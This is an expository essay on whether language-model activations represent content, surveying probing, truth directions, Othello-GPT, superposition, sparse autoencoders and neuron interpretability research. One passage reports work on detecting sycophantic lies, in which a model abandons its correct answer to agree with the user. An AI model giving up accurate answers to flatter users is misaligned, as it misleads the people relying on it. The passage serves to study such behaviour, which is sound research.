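Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the main theories of content to activations and conclude that language models represent the world. Their central example is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes identified from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered an activation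 so that the probes read a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. So the activations carried information about the board, and the model used it. Goldstein and Levinstein add that training resembles natural selection closely enough to satisfy functional theories of content, because it keeps the changes to a model's weights that reduce its errors. They don't think it matters that these changes, unlike mutations, aren't random.

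This is strong evidence that the model keeps track of something beyond the list of moves. In the example about Greg, it is less clear what the state represents. It might represent that Greg is a nurse, that the text describes Greg as a nurse, or that words such as "hospital" are likely to follow. Neander's approach seems to favour the second description, because the text is what the model can respond to. An approach like Millikan's might favour the third, because training rewarded the model for predicting upcoming words. The three descriptions are similar, but they are true in different circumstances. If the text is wrong about Greg's job, "Greg is a nurse" is false, but "The text describes Greg as a nurse" is still true.

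An experimenter could narrow the possible contents by adding to the text that Greg lied about his job. If the state changes even though the word "nurse" is still there, it tracks more than the word. But this test wouldn't show whether the state tracks what is true or what is true according to the text, and for a model that receives only text, the difference may rarely affect its predictions.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller doubt that such a model can connect its words to the world. They imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argue that when an islander invents a catapult, the octopus can't know what the messages about it mean. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this text affects a model's activations.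 The causal connection can also be indirect. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm, though neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, similarly argue that the history of the text in a model's training data may be enough for its words to refer to things. They draw on a tradition in which what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam, for example, could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. Even if a model's words refer in this way, its activations might not. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. The sentences might mean something even if the reader has no corresponding thoughts.

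Goldstein and Levinstein also distinguish representing the world from having beliefs about it. Most theories require beliefs to combine with desires to produce stable patterns of action, but a small change in a prompt can make a language model behave quite differently. They consider this the most serious objection to ascribing beliefs and desires to models. The variation might be compatible with beliefs and desires if each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs, or if a stable goal such as pleasing the user explains it. They found the evidence inconclusive, though their main examples of planned action were GPT-3 and GPT-4 playing short economic games. To measure stability, they propose varying the prompts in such games and recording how much a model's strategy changes. *AI Wellbeing* reports that almost all the theories it examines suggest that language agents, which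 use a language model to plan and act, can have both beliefs and desires.

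## Directions and curves that stand for concepts, 2013 to 2026

Before applying any theory of content to a language model, a researcher has to find the states that might have content. Single units are poor candidates because many of them respond to several apparently unrelated things. Most researchers look instead for directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across all the numbers in a vector, such as raising the first number by 2, lowering the second by 1, and so on.

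### From word vectors to activations

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, credit the idea that directions stand for concepts to work that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. Mikolov's team studied word vectors, which are lists of numbers, one list per word, that a network learns while predicting words from nearby words. They found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". A toy version has two numbers per word:

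$$\text{king}=(1,1),\quad \text{queen}=(1,-1),\quad \text{man}=(0,1),\quad \text{woman}=(0,-1)$$

Here king − man + woman = (1, −1), which is queen. The first number represents royalty and the second represents gender. In real word vectors neither property corresponds to a single number, but the arithmetic also works when each property is a direction that involves hundreds of numbers. The result is somewhat less impressive than it looks because, as Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016, the usual test excludes the three words in the question as answers, and without this rule the nearest word is often one of them.

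A word vector is the same wherever the word occurs, whereas an activation depends on the context. The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to activations. As Barez and colleagues state it, a concept corresponds to a direction φ if two things hold. Adding φ to an activation should shift the model's behaviour towards the concept, and the projection φ·h should measure roughly how strongly the concept is present in the activation h. On the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept has such a direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of them:

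$$h(x)\approx\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

The directions φ stay the same for every text, and only the strengths α depend on the text x. Under the weak version of the hypothesis, only some concepts are represented this way. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law. They add that even a direction that passes both tests may not be the only way the model represents the concept. For instance, a direction that makes a model refuse requests may be one of several structures involved in refusal.

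If the strong version were true and every direction had a name, a list of names and strengths would be a large part of an exact description of any activation. The list would not show which concept belongs with which.

### Reading a direction and adding to it

The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and converts it to a probability:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the constant b and the weights w, which form a direction.

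A probe that works on new texts is weak evidence by itself, because the text carries the information too. The model computes its activations from the text, so no probe can find more information in them than the text contains. What we want to know is whether the model has done some of the work of extracting it. To measure this, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a "floor", the score of a predictor that sees only surface features of the input, such as short sequences of letters. The adjusted score is the share of the possible improvement over the floor that the probe achieves:

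$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Garg applied this to well-known results. Earlier researchers had used probes to read the coordinates of named places from the activations of Llama-2 models. The letters in a place name already predict 61% of the variation in coordinates worldwide, but the probes achieved 63–77% of the improvement still possible beyond that. For places within New York City, the letters predict 33% of the variation and the published probes predicted 22% and 36%, so these results provide no evidence that the models have a map of the city. Other probes read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model's activations with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only words from the conversation was 92–98% accurate.

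To check whether the model uses the information, researchers often steer it by adding a multiple of a direction to an activation. But the best direction for reading a property may be the wrong one to add. Suppose a model represents truth with strength t along (1, 0) and some other feature with strength f along (1, 1). The activation is then

$$h=t\,(1,0)+f\,(1,1)=(t+f,\ f)$$

Suppose an activation is (t + f, f), where t represents truth and f represents another feature. We need the weights (1, −1) to read t, because (t + f) − f = t. But if we add (1, −1) to the activation, t rises by 2 and f falls by 1. We have to add (1, 0) to change truth alone. A classifier trained to separate true from false statements tends to learn something like the reading weights. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggested subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average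 for true ones. If the other feature is equally common in both groups, it cancels, and the difference is the direction to add to change truth alone.

### The Othello board

The clearest case of a direction with known content comes from Othello-GPT, Goldstein and Levinstein's central example. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it sandwiches. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small transformer only on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training, compared with 93.29% before. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

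The probes that read the board with an error rate of 1.7% were small nonlinear networks. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, which was not much better than on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda and colleagues showed that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong concept. When they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. Let s be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The colour of the disc is then s × m, with 1 for black and −1 for white. If the model has directions for s and m, no weighted sum of them gives their product, so no single direction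 stands for "black". A nonlinear probe can compute the product from s and m.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the new reading by steering the model. They added the direction for "mine" to turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.72 without steering. Erasing a disc worked even better, with 0.02 errors compared with 2.73.

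Garg later compared the probes with a predictor that used who had placed each disc but ignored flips. For black, white and empty, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the linear probe, so that probe's accuracy was no evidence that the model tracked the board. For "mine" and "yours", the same kind of predictor reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, so the model must have computed the flips. But Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the model also has a shortcut that doesn't depend on the flips.

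The early failure is a reason not to conclude too quickly that a state can't be expressed in words. In that case, the state looked tangled only while researchers described it in terms of black and white, and an ordinary English word fit it.

### The search for a truth direction

Nearly any declarative sentence can be true or false, so if a model had one direction for truth, researchers might be able to use it to tell which statements the model treats as true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, and the classifiers did well even on topics that were not in their training data.

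The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of their six probes then did worse than chance. They then trained probes on the unnegated versions of the test statements together with negated statements about a different topic. The probes still did poorly, so what they learned about negation from statements about companies did not carry over to statements about science. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method that needs no labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Its accuracy was 50–57%, close to guessing.

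They also had a more basic objection. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can confidently label as true or false. Nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed and found in textbooks. A probe could get the same score by learning whether statements are true, commonly believed, or found in textbooks.

Marks and Tegmark replied with simpler statements and more kinds of evidence. Their datasets used fixed templates for statements about the locations of cities ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers, along with negations and combinations of statements. They recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models at the full stop at the end of each statement. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the activations for true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. In both models, probes trained only on comparisons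 of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations.

The evidence suggests that the probes were not just detecting text that the model finds probable. For the 70-billion-parameter model, "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. A probe trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge in this way. Garg's floors also support this argument. Within the comparisons of numbers, short sequences of letters and words were enough to predict the right answer at least 97% of the time, so high scores there are weak evidence that a probe detects truth. But a text-only classifier trained on those comparisons scored 49% on the Spanish translations, where the published probes scored 97%.

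Marks and Tegmark tested steering by asking models to label Spanish translations "TRUE" or "FALSE" while adding or subtracting directions learned from other datasets. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels a true one, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they tried the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, using statements about cities and their negations. This direction scored 0.85 for making false statements count as true and 0.97 for the reverse. The weights of an ordinary classifier scored 0.33 and 0.52, although they classified the statements about equally well. We would expect this if the direction that best detects truth differs from the direction that best changes the model's answer.

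In one of the steering controls, a direction learned from probable and improbable text scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was a poor guide to truth. Successful steering towards "TRUE" is therefore weak evidence that a direction stands for truth in particular. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their statements can't distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed.

### Why negation reversed the probes

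Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation of the failures under negation. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions. One of them, G, tracks truth in general. The other, P, tracks truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. Write τ = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

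$$\tau\,(G+P)\ \text{for affirmative statements},\qquad \tau\,(G-P)\ \text{for negated ones}$$

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns approximately the direction G + P. When we apply it to a negated statement, its score is proportional to

$$\tau\,(G+P)\cdot(G-P)=\tau\,\big(|G|^2-|P|^2\big)$$

If P is longer than G, the score has the wrong sign for negated statements, so the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If P and G are the same length, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements, and if G is longer, it classifies them correctly. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can learn G alone. Bürger and colleagues built such a probe, which classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected more realistic lies with 95% accuracy. They could not rule out that G is a combination of other features that happens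 to work on their tests.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all of these cases inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones at every layer. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes got almost every negated statement wrong. In these layers, P accounted for much more of the difference between true and false statements than G did. By layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two were about equal, and in the middle layers G accounted for more and the probes worked. So researchers who look at different layers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, had already suspected that whether probes work on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

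### One truth direction or many?

Poulis and colleagues also found limits that negation does not explain. They scored probes by how often they ranked a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. On statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund," a probe trained on the same task scored 0.82, but a probe trained on lists of only two cities scored 0.57. The activations carried information about the harder statements that the direction from the easier ones missed. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new truth direction was almost at right angles to the old one. The models they tested had at most about 9 billion parameters.

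*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested truth probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics in a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on any of these worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its original answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the user had asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements broke the instruction. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction existed even though training on single datasets had not found it.

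Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. After they removed the general directions, they could still train a probe that worked on one kind of truth and scored near chance on the rest. Training a model to be a chat assistant also seems to move truth directions apart. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before that training and 0.62 after.

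The evidence that the model uses the general direction is weaker. In steering tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, most of the specific directions raised the probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while the general direction lowered it. All the effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions, which suits directions learned from facts. Still, a direction that classifies every kind of statement correctly could be a mixture of several directions that the model uses separately. A researcher could then use it to tell true statements from false ones even though no single state in the model stood for truth.

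In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one way a model trained to predict text, much of it false, could come to represent truth. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. In such text, recognising that a statement is false helps to predict what follows. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a direction. On this account, a truth direction represents what kind of text the model is processing, which helps to explain why role-play and flattery interfere with it.

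### A word, a predicate or a sentence

A direction for "nurse", like the word "nurse", is neither true nor false on its own. An activation with a large component along that direction is closer to a claim, because it occurs at a particular place in a particular text. At the full stop after "Laura is a nurse", for example, it might represent that the person just mentioned is a nurse. The direction would then correspond to the predicate "is a nurse", and something else in the activations would have to represent the subject.

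Whole sentences can express exactly what the Othello directions stand for. Nanda and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each of the 64 squares and each of its three possible states, so a large component along one of them means, for example, "E6 holds one of my discs". But this result isn't evidence that the model has separate parts for E6 and "mine", because directions fitted square by square would work even if it had no such parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's node for "A&B" similarly had the content of a complex sentence without its structure.

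A truth direction would correspond to "This statement is true", where "this" refers to whatever the model has just processed. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The Spanish word 'nariz' means 'nose'" could have the same component along that direction, so we couldn't tell from it which sentence the model had read. To express the content of the activation for the first sentence, we would also need the components that represent Paris and France. The truth component is arguably not part of that content. In Chalmers's terms it is closer to an attitude, since it might mark the difference between representing that Greg is a nurse and accepting it. The experiments also leave open whether the direction stands for "true", "commonly believed" or "the sort of thing that goes with this text".

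### Days on a circle

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't fit on a single line. Sunday comes just before Monday, but a line from Monday to Sunday would put them furthest apart. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that several language models arrange the days in one circle and the months of the year in another. The models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When the researchers moved an activation to a different place on a circle, the answers changed to match.

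If we put Monday at (1, 0) and space the days evenly, the next few are roughly

$$\text{Tuesday}=(0.62,\,0.78),\quad \text{Wednesday}=(-0.22,\,0.97),\quad \text{Thursday}=(-0.90,\,0.43)$$

and Sunday is (0.62, −0.78). The circle lies in a plane, so we can still write each day as a sum of two directions. But the strengths along those directions are not concepts in their own right. A first coordinate of 0.62 means "Tuesday or Sunday", and if we rotated the axes it would mean something else. Engels and colleagues therefore treat the circle as one feature with two dimensions. Anyone who tried to name its two directions separately would fail, and might wrongly conclude that the model was using a concept for which English has no word. The points themselves have perfectly good names.

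### What a numeral states and what a formula adds

Numbers have a more elaborate arrangement. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 approximately as

$$h(a)\approx C\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\right)$$

where C is a table of fitted weights. Each value of T gives a circle that the numbers go round once every T steps. Together with the straight-line term a, a circle becomes a helix, like the thread of a screw. The models appear to add numbers by adding their angles. The positions for 37 + 25 work out as follows, in fractions of a full turn.

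| Circle | Position of 37 | What it states about 37 | Position of 25 | Position of the sum, 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 1/2 | It is odd | 1/2 | 0 |
| T = 5 | 2/5 | It leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| T = 10 | 7/10 | Its last digit is 7 | 5/10 | 2/10 |
| T = 100 | 37/100 | Its last two digits are 37 | 25/100 | 62/100 |

The sentence "The number is 37" states the content of the whole arrangement exactly, and each circle has an exact sentence of its own. The formula adds how the model stores the number. For example, it implies that 37 and 47 share a point on the circle for T = 10 and also on the circle for T = 2, because their difference is a multiple of both 10 and 2. It also shows why the same operation, adding angles, works for every pair of numbers. Putting all this into words would take either a great many sentences about individual numbers or one that restates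 the formula in words.

But these facts are about how the model stores a number, not about the content it stores. The model's way of storing 37 is much more detailed than the numeral, just as a handwritten "37" has more detail than the number it stands for. So the helix doesn't support the argument that content can be finer than words. It does show that a state can be structured differently from an expression that captures its content exactly. The numeral has a part for 3 and a part for 7, while the helix has a circle for the last digit but none that records the 3 alone.

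### Counts and probabilities

The case for finer content is stronger when the quantity is continuous or when the model tracks it only approximately. Gurnee and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model must track how many characters are already on the line, and it represents this count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions, where nearby counts have similar activations. Attention heads estimate how much room is left by comparing this curve with another that represents the line width.

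A numeral can express any exact count, but a position on the curve may not correspond to one count, because the model's estimate can be spread across several neighbouring ones. "There are 42 characters on this line" would then be too precise, and "There are about 42 characters on this line" would be closer. An exact description might have to give both the middle and the spread of the estimate, which a sentence can do with two numbers.

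Shai and colleagues (2024) went further and looked for whole probability distributions. They trained small transformers on sequences from artificial processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Suppose there are three hidden states, A, B and C. An ideal observer who sees only the symbols would keep three probabilities that add up to 1, and we can draw these as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each new symbol x moves the point according to the rule

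$$b'_j=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,P(x,j\mid i)}{\sum_{i,k} b_i\,P(x,k\mid i)}$$

where b is the old set of probabilities, b′ is the new one, and P(x, j | i) is the chance that the process emits x and moves to state j when it is in state i. For some processes, the points that the observer can reach form an intricate fractal pattern. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle reproduced this pattern. The map is a kind of probe, so it shows that the information is there and not that the network uses it.

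"The process is probably in state A" is true of a large region of the triangle, while "The probabilities of A, B and C are 50%, 30% and 20%" picks out one point. No language has a separate word for every point, which supports the claim that content can be finer than ordinary vocabulary. It doesn't show that content is finer than sentences, because sentences can give percentages as precisely as they can give colour codes.

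Finding the right scale for an activation's position is harder than writing down the digits. Shai and colleagues knew which hidden states their percentages referred to because they had designed those states. Nobody has a list of the hidden states that a model might track in ordinary text, so we might be able to measure an activation's position to many decimal places without yet being able to name the dimensions we are measuring.

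## Many features in one vector: superposition and its critics, 2022 to 2026

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis treats an activation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept present. A vector of 3,584 numbers has room for only 3,584 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that can discuss nursing, Othello and Spanish vocabulary presumably needs more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a small network can learn to store more features than its vectors have dimensions, which they call superposition. Because the directions are not quite at right angles, a feature that is present also changes the readings of others, an effect called interference.

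### Three features in two dimensions

The network in these experiments receives a list *x* of feature strengths, compresses it into a shorter vector *h*, and tries to rebuild the list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Each column of the table *W* is the direction for one feature. To read a feature back, the network multiplies *h* by that feature's direction and adds a constant from *b*. The function ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero.

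Suppose there are three features, for nurses, physicists and lawyers, and *h* has only two numbers. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{nurse}=(1,\,0),\quad \text{physicist}=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad \text{lawyer}=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The product of any two of these vectors is −0.5. With *b* set to zero, the network reads them as follows.

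| Present at strength 1 | Vector *h* | Readings for nurse, physicist, lawyer | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Nurse and physicist | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only the nurse is present, the network recovers the strengths exactly, even though it stores three features in two numbers. When the physicist is also present, the network recovers half the true strength of each. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the vector is the same as if none were present.

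Better reading vectors would not solve this. We could read Smolensky's overlapping roles without error because the role vectors were linearly independent, but three vectors in two dimensions never are. For example, nurse and physicist each at half strength give the same vector as nurse and physicist each at full strength with lawyer at half. Any sentence that chose between these two descriptions would be more specific than the vector.

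But such mixtures may rarely occur. If each of three features is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are present in only about 1% of the cases where at least one is. If each is present half the time, the figure is 57%. So rare features seldom interfere with one another, and a network can gain more from storing an extra feature than it loses in accuracy.

The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained behaved accordingly. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them. Five equally important features that were each present 5% of the time formed a regular pentagon. Networks also learned negative values of *b*, which cut small false readings to zero. Without the ReLU, superposition was never worthwhile. Longer vectors make superposition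 easier because they have room for very many directions that are nearly at right angles. These networks were tiny and their data artificial, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real models.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a model's activations are in superposition, we can't read their features off the individual numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover the features. Slightly simplified from the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its research on interpretability, it rebuilds an activation *x* as

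$$\hat x=b+\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+c_i)$$

Each $d_i$ is an entry in a learned dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that entry. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding $x$ accurately with few entries at a time. Researchers or language models then read the texts that activate an entry and name it. For the last full stop in the text about Greg and Laura, the active entries and their strengths might be "nurses, 2.1; physicists, 3.4; two people introduced, 1.2".

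In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers found them generally interpretable and could change the model's output by strengthening or weakening individual features.

SAEs do not rebuild activations perfectly, however. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model's predictions become when the activations at a single layer are replaced with the copies made by one of the best SAEs of the time. They usually became about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who studied Othello-GPT, broadly agreed but thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do well. Even without that conversion, any clear drop in performance means that the SAE has left out something the model uses, so the list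 of entries is not an exact description. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that activations encode how features combine as well as which ones are present, and an ordinary SAE finds only the features.

A dictionary's entries also depend on its size and on chance. In a larger dictionary, an entry for nurses might split into entries for hospital nurses, nurses in novels and the verb "to nurse". Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learned different features. In one dictionary of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features also turned up in other runs. SAEs are not always the best practical tool either. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models and detecting concepts in them.

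### Is there one correct list?

Splitting alone is not much of a problem, because two dictionaries that divide an activation differently might both be right, just as "Greg is a nurse" and "Greg is a hospital nurse" can both be true.

The problem is harder if the model itself uses both ways of dividing the vector. Suppose it represents an elephant by adding directions for being large, being grey and having a trunk. Some later layers respond to the separate attributes, and others respond to the combination as an elephant. A list of only attributes or only animals would leave out something the model uses, while a list of both would count the same part of the vector twice. So no single list of features that add up to the activation would contain everything the model uses.

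This is compatible with exact expressibility. "There is an elephant" and "There is a large grey animal with a trunk" could both express the model's state exactly, if the state is accurate in just the circumstances where each sentence is true. But it is a problem for the claim that activations are structured like sentences, because that claim requires some fact about what their parts are. Guarini's reply to Fodor and McLaughlin suggests that the parts are whatever the rest of the network responds to. An ordinary SAE is trained only on the activations, so it can't determine which parts those are.

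*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem is more general, and that many common questions about networks have no unique answer because several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. This is close to Quine's worry about rival translations, although researchers can rule out some explanations by restricting which ones are admissible or by intervening on the network in more targeted ways.

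The strengths in such a list may also not work like amounts. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Hewitt optimised these vectors to have odd effects, so they don't show that a model's own features behave this way. But we can no longer assume that doubling the strength of a direction doubles the amount of the concept.

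### Are neurons readable after all?

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed unreadable. A neuron here is a unit in the middle of an MLP that computes a single number from the residual stream and adds that number times a fixed vector back to the stream. Many neurons appear *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated things, and superposition seemed to explain why.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity. A neuron might also look polysemantic because it tracks a single property that the researcher doesn't understand. For example, someone who had never heard of entropy might think that a quantity that rises both when ice melts and when two gases mix tracks two unrelated things.

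Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that researchers misread the standard evidence for superposition, including some of Cammarata's own. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a feature for cars in InceptionV1, an image classifier, seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons for later neurons to read back. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and nobody seems to have published a second circuit with this structure.

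The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car. If lack of space caused superposition, those neurons should have combined unrelated things.

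The essay reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job.

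That choice matters for a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" and, during training, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". This history makes the combination seem sensible. But if the neuron still responds to the bare letters, later layers may receive the same signal for both, and the neuron's content would be something like "'iy' or DIY". Disjunctions of this kind were a problem for causal theories of content, and knowing how this one arose doesn't remove it.

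*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the view more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which only some groups of neurons process each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced what drives each neuron and what its output affects, and grouped its activity into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had likewise found that a model's computation is as sparse in terms of MLP neurons as in terms of SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control one behaviour.

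A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* with measurements on 23 open models. They counted how many neurons each model needs per token to keep its prediction error within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

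The number of neurons involved matters more for expressibility than their share of the total. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line label, a nearly complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes one full stop would take about 286,000 lines. Many lines would probably repeat or refine one another, so a summary could be much shorter, but it might convey only the gist.

### What a neuron adds

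Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output, whereas most earlier work had examined what makes them fire. Their study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, was a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They used a tool called the J-lens to translate neurons' output vectors into words, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

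One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper, although it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so an interpreter may not need a new vocabulary for each layer. They report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do.

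The 1% figure is compatible with neurons that fire for unrelated reasons on different occasions, as the John neuron does. It also depends on the J-lens and on a judgement about which concepts are related. The John neuron's contribution seems closer to a word the model is about to write than to a person. On an account like Millikan's, the neuron might represent the name "John", and other parts of the model would have to determine which John the text is about.

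### Facts spread over readable parts

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have expected this, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. For the location of the Space Needle, for example, they might represent Seattle, Washington State and famous towers.

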